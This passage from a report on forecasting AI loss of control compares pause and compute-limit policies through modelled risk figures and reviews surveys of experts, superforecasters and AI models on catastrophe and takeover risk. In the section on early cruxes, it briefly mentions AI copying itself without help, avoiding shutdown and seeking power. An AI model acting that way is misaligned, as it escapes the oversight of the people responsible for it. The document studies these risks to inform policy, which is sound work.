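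The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, but its account of what would happen if governments adopted the plan is a prediction. The project puts the probability of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, though Kokotajlo had revised his own estimate by the time he spoke to Lawfare in early August. Even with Plan A, he gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Under current race conditions, he thinks loss of control is more likely than not.

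A plan that would remove most of the risk changes the forecast little if it is unlikely to be adopted. For example, if the risk of catastrophe is 50% without the plan and 15% with it, the unconditional forecast is about 48% when the chance of adoption is 5%, and 43% when it is 20%.

The plan may not cause all of the drop from 50% to 15%. Two governments that signed such a deal would probably take the danger seriously in other ways too, so the risk would be lower than average even without the deal. On the other hand, they might sign only after a disaster had shown how dangerous AI had become. To estimate the plan's own effect, a forecaster has to imagine today's governments carrying it out.

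### Delays of days, weeks and months

Measures that companies or governments have adopted or proposed for the near future are much smaller. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay a pretraining run (the long first stage of training a new model) by six weeks. The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* how long this and other measures would delay dangerous AI.

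| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic delays one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| Companies wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks for an AI that matches top human AI researchers, 4 weeks for top-expert-dominating AI |
| The same wait, but 60–90 days | About 2 months, and 3.5–5 months |

All these figures are medians from the AI Futures Project's model. The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this effect. A waiting period causes a longer delay because it applies to every new AI model, so the lost time adds up. Anthropic has also promised to try a 14-day wait, but the estimate assumes that the requirement stays in force throughout takeoff.

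A three-day delay changes a forecast most when the deadline falls just as the hazard peaks. In Gan's model of a full-speed takeoff, a three-day delay at the end of the 18 months lowers the risk by the deadline from 75% to 72%. Moving the deadline three days later brings the risk back to 75%, so the delay only postpones it. A delay lowers the total risk only if people use the time to make later systems safer.

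Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stronger policy, in which auditors would check how companies use their computing power and a cap would limit capability research to 15% of it from January 2027. They estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion, the stage when AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think the delay would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover, so they say governments should use the year to set up a more lasting policy such as Plan A.

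### Policies tested against a rival

All of these estimates raise the question of what other countries would do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country to the takeoff model. The leader has just reached the Automated Coder, and the follower is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which closes about 11% of the capability gap each month. Either country's AI can cause a catastrophe, and the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

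The results depend on whether the danger ends when one country reaches top-expert-dominating AI. In Gan's baseline, the first arrival ends the danger from both countries, for instance because the winner uses its AI to defend against the other's. In the alternative, each country remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe from either country while the follower races.

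| Leader's policy | First arrival ends the danger | Both countries complete takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months, with research computing moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pause for 12 months, with all computing used for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Limit capability research to 5% of computing, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Use only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
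| Keep the monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

In the race, the leader's AI causes a catastrophe in 67% of futures and the follower's AI does in 13%. The leader's figure would be 75% without the follower, but it is lower in the race because the follower's AI sometimes causes a catastrophe first.

The pause with safety research reduces the total to 29%. The leader moves half its computing power from capability research to safety, which makes safety knowledge grow about 2.2 times as fast as usual. The leader can pause for at most twelve months before the follower catches up.

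*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes restraint in building more capable AI from progress in making AI safe. In Gan's model, restraint achieves little unless safety research continues. A pause in which all the computing power serves customers leaves the risk at 71%.

The forecast rises from 29% to 94% if the follower's development also runs to completion. The leader is much safer after its pause, but the follower still goes through an entire takeoff at full speed with much less safety knowledge. The forecast falls to 62% if the follower learns about safety at the leader's usual rate, and to 47% if it keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

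The risk ceiling lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% when there is no rival, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97% when there is one. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, when the monthly hazard is highest, which gives the follower time to catch up. Two very capable systems are then in development at once, one of them with no limits, and it takes longer for either country to finish. The follower's share of the risk rises from 13% to 47%. A rule that allows only older models in AI research has a similar but smaller effect, because most of its delay also comes late. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay across the whole takeoff, so the follower has less opportunity to catch up.

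This nearly reverses the AI Futures Project's August ranking of its options. The comparison is not quite fair, because the group would relax the limit on risk if China sped up, while Gan's ceiling stays fixed. Still, it shows that a policy can reduce the risk from one country while raising the risk for everyone, so a forecast of loss of control anywhere in the world cannot use a figure for American companies alone.

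Gan calls the inputs illustrative and "not identified causal estimates". The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, like the 75%, come from the AI Futures Project. With a 36-month takeoff, the forecast is 87% under the race and 49% under the best pause. The large differences between policies deserve more attention than the percentages, and the most important assumption is how the first arrival responds to its rival.

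### How long an agreement could last

If both countries pause for 12 months, Gan's baseline risk is 27%, hardly better than the 29% from a pause by the leader alone. The advantage of an agreement is that it can last longer. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2%. But if both countries have to complete takeoff before the danger ends, the risk with a 24-month pause is still 79%.

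A long pause becomes harder to maintain because computing power keeps growing while AI capabilities stay fixed. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years it would need less than six, even though the capability gap has not changed. The leader therefore has less time to discover the cheating and respond, and both sides have to pay for closer monitoring.

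Gan models a joint pause as a game in which each country gains from pausing together but is tempted to advance in secret. The agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs less than each country gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, that is 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement. If the countries also verify that both do the same safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts 25.5 months.

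Plan A calls for a five-year pause, and one of its principles is to let other countries catch up. This makes Gan's problem worse because it shortens the time available to respond to cheating. A country six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, and the two countries would never reach an agreement at the example's monitoring cost. Under another of the plan's principles, a breakdown of the deal would lead to the destruction of all computing power built since the deal began. This could help because a cheat could no longer count on using that computing power. Whether Plan A would work depends largely on whether governments would carry out this threat, and whether they could do so before the cheat won.

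### Objections to slowing down

Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland disagrees mainly about the last point. He reads Amodei as expecting that a slowdown within the US would make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he thinks the US should resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

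A slowdown may also be infeasible for legal reasons. The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation. In the comments on its proposal, one reader replied that no existing law clearly allows this, and that passing a new one and writing the rules would take four to six years. The Automated Coder might arrive well before then. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, such as after the attacks of September 2001. Both could be right, since Congress may move slowly until a disaster and very fast afterwards. In that case, Congress would pass the law mostly in futures that are already dangerous, and the risk in those futures would be a poor measure of the law's effect.

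The AI Futures Project argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, because much of China's progress comes from copying American AI. It makes this argument in response to the objection that a pause only shifts the risk to rivals. It estimates that the US leads by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, and the US could speed up again before then. It adds that American companies cannot yet protect their work from foreign spies. If the US races ahead, China might therefore steal the most dangerous systems almost immediately, whereas the US could end up with a larger lead if companies used a slowdown to improve security.

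Gan's results support this reply for a pause of up to a year, if the first country to finish can protect itself and others from the second. Without that protection, the pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. People who disagree about whether the US should slow down alone may be disagreeing about this protection, which none of these sources examines in much detail.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, but that matching the speed of development to society's readiness might not be. Leicht expects governments to try this soon and worries that they will choose a bad design if no better one is available. This is a reason for forecasters to give some probability to policies that fail or backfire.

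### Putting the policy branches together

The last example combines these possibilities in a forecast for 2035. All its numbers are invented.

| Branch | Probability | Risk within it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new limits | 50% | 20% | 10.0% |
| Limits in the US only | 30% | 14% | 4.2% |
| International agreement that holds | 10% | 4% | 0.4% |
| International agreement that collapses | 10% | 22% | 2.2% |
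| All branches | 100% | | 16.8% |

Averaging over all the policies lowers the forecast from 20% to 16.8%. If limits are adopted and then collapse, the risk is higher than with no limits, because the countries resume the race with the computing power they have built up.

The table can also show where effort would help most. It gives agreements a 20% chance, and half of them collapse, so their average risk is 13%. If diplomats doubled the chance of an agreement to 40%, with all the added probability coming from the branch with no new limits, the forecast would fall to 15.4%. It would also fall to 15.4% if they left the chance at 20% but made nine in ten agreements hold instead of five in ten.

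Both sums assume that moving a future to another row gives it that row's risk. That is true only if 14%, 4% and 22% are the risks that would result from each policy in a typical future. If the forecaster estimated them by imagining the futures most likely to adopt each policy, the 16.8% would still be a sound forecast, but the diplomats could not rely on either 15.4% figure.

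## What do experts, superforecasters and AI models say when asked?

Nobody has data on how often people lose control of advanced AI, so the risk in each policy branch has to come from judgement, as do most other numbers in these models. Elicitation means using a structured method to obtain probability judgements from people or AI models. The results depend heavily on how the organisers word the question, whom they ask, what they reward and how they combine the answers, and on whether the participants discuss their answers.

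### How the method affects the answer

Wording can change an answer enormously. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an experiment that asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a 1-in-X chance and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Few people have a settled estimate of this chance, so they probably take cues from the format.

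A 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, found a similar effect. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so AI that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

The survey's questions about risk gave more consistent results. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four versions of the question about outcomes like human extinction had a median answer of 5%, and the other had a median of 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing, in which "extinction" included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Whether or not this inflated the answers, it combined two events, so the 5% doesn't show how likely respondents thought each one was.

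The estimates also depend on who is asked. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers, so a panel of specialists in AI risk will tend to give high estimates. But a panel without them would lack people who know the arguments well. One commenter on the 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* complained of an echo chamber, in which organisers invite people partly because they share certain ideas, have them read memos by the group's central figures, and then report their votes as the opinion of the field.

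Organisers may also let participants discuss the question and revise their answers over several rounds. Discussion can spread information that only a few of them had, but it can also lead people to defer to a confident or famous colleague, so some methods keep the answers anonymous.

Rewards for accuracy work well when a question resolves soon. A common penalty is the Brier score, (r − x)², where r is the probability the forecaster reports and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 20% can expect an average penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20% and 0.1825 for reporting 5%, so they do better by reporting what they believe. In general, reporting r while believing p adds (r − p)² to the expected penalty. But someone who believes 1% and reports 0.1% adds only 0.00008, so the score gives forecasters little incentive to be careful with small probabilities.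 It is also impossible to reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction after it happens. Organisers sometimes reward people for predicting what other participants will say instead.

Most of the studies below combine the answers by reporting the median, which a few extreme answers hardly affect. This helps if those answers are careless, but it is a drawback if they come from people who know something the others don't. A single median also doesn't show how uncertain each expert is or how much the experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), each of these accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts.

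### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute, 169 forecasters took part, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. The tournament had four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accurate predictions and persuasive explanations.

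In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that the tournament asked about extinction and catastrophe separately. The superforecasters' medians were 2% for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity and 0.4% for extinction from AI. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's figure for extinction from AI as about 3%, without naming the group. This is presumably the experts' median, since it is far above the superforecasters'.

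Even after months of discussion, individual answers varied much more than the medians. Without the seven people who put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers still ran from about one in a million to 37%.

### Why concerned experts said 20% and sceptics 0.12%

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and the institute found them through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

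In one study, a group concerned about AI and a group of sceptics forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the study, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap does not measure how divided experts are in general.

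The institute found moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement between sceptical and concerned participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Both groups thought AI would probably become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. If an AI catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's median probability of catastrophe by its median probability of such AI gives a rough conditional risk of 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. In a chain of conditional probabilities that began with powerful AI, nearly all of their disagreement would therefore be about the later steps.

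The institute identified four questions on which the groups' expectations differed:

- How long will it take for AI to go far beyond humans in all relevant fields?
- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
- Would it remain difficult for a very advanced AI to kill everyone?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group put most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium.

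The participants also said when they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future. This event resembles loss of control more than extinction does, although people might give up that role willingly. The median dates were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Someone can therefore give a low forecast for 2100 and still expect humans to stop running the world eventually.

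The two groups reached these answers from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. It also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics tended to distrust.

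In the comments on the study, one reader suggests that this last difference follows from the positions themselves. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts it has to explain how it would happen. Another reader replies that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for their length, and that failing to persuade skilled forecasters is a bad sign. The second reader has a point, but the sceptics' failure to persuade the experts is a bad sign for their case too.

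### Events that would change a forecast early

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100 and would usually be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median pair of participants by only 1.2 points. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were even weaker cruxes.

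The concerned group's best questions were mostly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. The security incidents of 2026 are closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted than anything available in 2023, though they fall well short of an attempt to take power.

From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute applied the same idea to a set of questions by building conditional trees. It used interviews and forecasts from AI experts to find early events that would be most informative about AI risk. A conditional tree starts with one such event and splits into one branch where it happens and another where it does not. Each branch then splits again on the question that is most informative in that situation.

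An invented example shows how to compare two questions. A forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. Question A has a 40% chance of a "yes", which would raise the forecast to 26%, while a "no" would lower it to 16%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to equal today's forecast:

0.40 × 26% + 0.60 × 16% = 20%.

The expected size of the change from question A is 0.40 × 6 + 0.60 × 4, or 4.8 percentage points. A "yes" to question B would raise the forecast to 60% but has only a 2% chance, and a "no" would lower the forecast to about 19.2%. The expected change from question B is 0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 0.8, or about 1.6 points. Question A is therefore the better one to put at the top of the tree, even though a "yes" to question B would be much more alarming.

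Each link in a chain is a step towards the catastrophe, but a question in a tree only has to be informative about whether the catastrophe will happen. A failed safety test might therefore belong near the top of the tree even if it causes no harm. Splitting on each event in turn also deals with a problem in the adversarial collaboration, where the institute did not know how participants would change their minds if several related cruxes resolved together.

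### The expert panel in mid-2026

The most detailed recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

The main question was how likely AI is to directly cause a global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Respondents answered it for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The last column of the table gives the experts' unconditional median, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

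| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The institute describes the risk under rapid progress as roughly five times the risk under slow progress, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is 12.5. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the risk is higher under rapid progress because policy and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

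These figures are not estimates of the probability of losing control, because AI that obeys people could cause such a catastrophe and an AI takeover might kill far fewer people.

The respondents also estimated the probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, and the median expert put it at 15% by 2100 under rapid progress. The institute calculated each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total risk, and the median was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Respondents with high ratios thought AI would become involved in almost every kind of catastrophe, while those with low ratios thought the main dangers without AI were substantial.

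The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such a disaster, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough unconditional chance by 2035 of 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters. Both groups thought the most likely causes were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks.

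The superforecasters gave the higher answer, although they were the sceptics in the earlier studies. Their timelines for AI capabilities are also at least as short as the experts'. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the previous wave, reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

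Other questions in the ninth wave concerned harm that doesn't require loss of control. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, under rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The median expert also predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 would be $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress.

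### When governments might restrict a release

Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release for safety reasons. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction cited EU powers that took effect in August 2026 and Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected a late one thought that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate a product's use instead of its release.

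On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

The 50% is hard to use as the probability of a policy branch because the question excludes restrictions imposed after release, some of which could be severe, and includes a short delay to a single product. Such a delay might not stop the company from using the same system in its own research, where most of the danger arises in models of takeoff.

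### Why medians need not add up

One person's forecasts for the separate scenarios and for the future as a whole must obey the law of total probability, but a group's medians need not, because each median can come from a different person. In this invented example, three forecasters each obey the law exactly.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
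| First | 10% | 1% | 2% | 1.1% |
| Second | 50% | 0% | 20% | 10.0% |
| Third | 90% | 2% | 10% | 9.2% |
| Median | 50% | 1% | 10% | 9.2% |

Applying the law of total probability to the medians gives 0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 10%, or 5.5%, but the median overall risk is 9.2%. Means can also produce this kind of mismatch, unless everyone gives the scenarios the same probabilities.

The panel's actual medians have this feature. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the unconditional 2% for 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, since 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The figures for 2030 imply about 24%, and those for 2100 imply 37.5%. These three implied chances should be equal, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 whichever deadline the question uses. But the panel's scenarios also include one with moderate progress, and the risk within it could account for the difference,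 so the mismatch does not show that any expert was inconsistent.

### A vote share that looked like a probability

Combining the scenarios properly requires a probability for each, and an earlier wave of the panel seemed to provide them. When the institute launched the panel in November 2025, it reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

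The question actually asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute chose this wording so that it could reward good answers without deciding for itself which scenario had come true. But a predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 23%. So should someone who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone on the panel will call it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. Only the second person gives any chance, 23%, to rapid progress being the clear verdict.

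A reader pointed out this error, and titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 timelines model, helped convince the Forecasting Research Institute of it. The institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expected 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario. Soon afterwards, titotal published a full explanation of the error.

The mistake makes 23% and 28% unsuitable as the weights, but it does not affect the ninth wave's conditional forecasts, which estimate the risk within each scenario. The same reader also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher. One of the researchers replied that "best matching" would cover futures with even less progress, and that other panel members thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

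### AIRO: asking AI models instead

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The combined forecast is the unweighted median of the four models' forecasts, which is the average of the middle two.

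The Forecasting Research Institute says AI models are worth asking because they can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired, and can answer them again whenever the news changes. It also reports that in July an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark, though those questions resolve much sooner than 2050.

The table compares the models' forecasts from 10 September with the panel experts' unconditional medians from May and June. The questions were worded similarly but not identically. Every row concerns the death of about a tenth of humanity.

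| Event | Panel experts | AIRO |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The models' probability of an AI catastrophe within 12 months was 0.01%. Their figures convert to a hazard rate of about 0.29% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about half that over the following 50 years, which implies that the danger peaks before mid-century.

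The models' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times the experts'. Part of the gap may be due to timing, because the experts answered before that summer's security incidents became public and the models answered afterward. The models may also weigh the same evidence differently.

The four models' forecasts are not independent, since two of the models come from OpenAI, two come from Anthropic, and all four have probably learned from much of the same text, including earlier forecasts by people. Their forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 still differ, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The median was 6%, so the other two must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, well above Opus 5. Using the mean instead would lower the combined forecast to about 5.3%.

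The AIRO dashboard's most relevant question for forecasting loss of control is a separate one on whether AI will enable the disempowerment of humanity. The percentages above do not answer it because they all refer to outcomes involving mass death. Other questions cover the total harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents. An incident can reach a threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage, so the probability of reaching it is not the probability of 100,000 deaths.

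The models also forecast risk conditional on how capable AI becomes. Each one predicts the top score on Epoch AI's index six months ahead, then estimates the risk if the score is higher or lower than expected. In September their median prediction for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, a level it gave AI a one in four chance of exceeding, the group's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Applying that factor to the 0.47% gives about 0.67%. As with a pause, seeing a high score is different from causing one, so the factor does not measure how much danger someone would add by making AI more capable. The institute has also published preliminary forecasts conditional on policies.

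### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, reading each other's reasons and revising their answers. According to IDM, the experts came from 37 countries and from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and took part in three rounds in late 2025.

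The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. For each, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual and if society adopted cost-effective safeguards. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary by the study's team, defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy also counted.

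Under business as usual, the experts put 18 of the 24 risks above 10%. With safeguards, every estimate fell, but all 24 stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. When the experts named their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power and 21.6% dangerous capabilities.

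"Dangerous capabilities" is the category closest to loss of control. MIT Sloan describes it as covering AI that can improve itself, act autonomously or persuade people, and that causes mass harm through misuse, misalignment or the concentration of power. An expert could therefore give this category a high probability while expecting people to stay in charge of the AI.

The study's results concern a loss of $100 billion, a far smaller event than the death of a tenth of humanity, so they are hard to compare with the panel's much less alarming 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The panel's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage is a closer match, and the median expert's answers to it imply a chance of about 16% by 2031.

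The Delphi and panel estimates are still hard to reconcile. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The risks surely overlap, since one cyberattack could count under several headings, and the Delphi threshold includes damage to democracy and privacy, which the panel's question leaves out. But the Delphi experts may also have slightly overestimated each item on a long list. Asking them for the chance that at least one of the 24 risks happens would have been a simple way to check.

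### Surveys of researchers and security officials

Some recent surveys of AI researchers report attitudes instead of probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which the team believes is the largest of its kind. It covered attitudes to a range of issues, to find out whether the extreme promises and threats in public debate reflect what researchers think.

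*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy preference doesn't imply a particular probability, since one researcher might want to slow down because of a 2% risk while another accepts a 20% risk for the sake of the benefits.

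One survey did ask about loss of control by name. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says the respondents were very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. This is hard to interpret without a definition of operating outside human control. It could mean that nobody can stop the AI, or only that nobody supervises each of its actions, which is already true of many AI agents.

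The survey also asked respondents whether the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI was above or below the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that 61% said it was at or above that level. The answer depends on both the risk someone expects and the risk they would accept, so an official who expects 2% and would accept 1% gives the same answer as one who expects 50% and would accept 40%. The survey closed before the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, which Tkeshelashvili is sure would have influenced the results.

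## How accurate have these forecasters been so far?

The survey estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so it would help to know which forecasters to trust. The usual test is to compare forecasts with what happened, but for loss of control the result would come too late to act on. We would also learn little from it, because the event can happen at most once. If humans still control AI in 2070, that outcome will be consistent with forecasts of both 5% and 20%.

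The inputs are easier to check because benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI all have known values within a year or two. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a research proposal, recommends tournaments that keep scoring forecasters on short-term accuracy while testing new methods for long-term questions. Debates about those questions tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

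### How the Brier score works

A forecaster's Brier score is the average squared difference between their probabilities and the outcomes over a set of questions. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and another gives it 20%, and lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.05² = 0.0025 and 0.20² = 0.04. If it does, they score 0.95² = 0.9025 and 0.80² = 0.64. If the real chance is 20%, the second forecaster is right, but the first still scores better four times out of five. Over 40 independent questions of this kind, the first forecaster has about an 8% chance of coming out ahead. We can therefore learn a lot about a forecaster from several dozen outcomes but very little from one.

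### The 2022 tournament, three years later

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The biggest surprises in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong…* were about AI. The table shows the probability each group of forecasters gave to the results AI achieved.

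| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are closely related because the same improvements in language models lie behind them all, so it is fairer to say that each group made one large mistake than four separate ones. The superforecasters' mistake was larger. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' numbers about 1 in 500.

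Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

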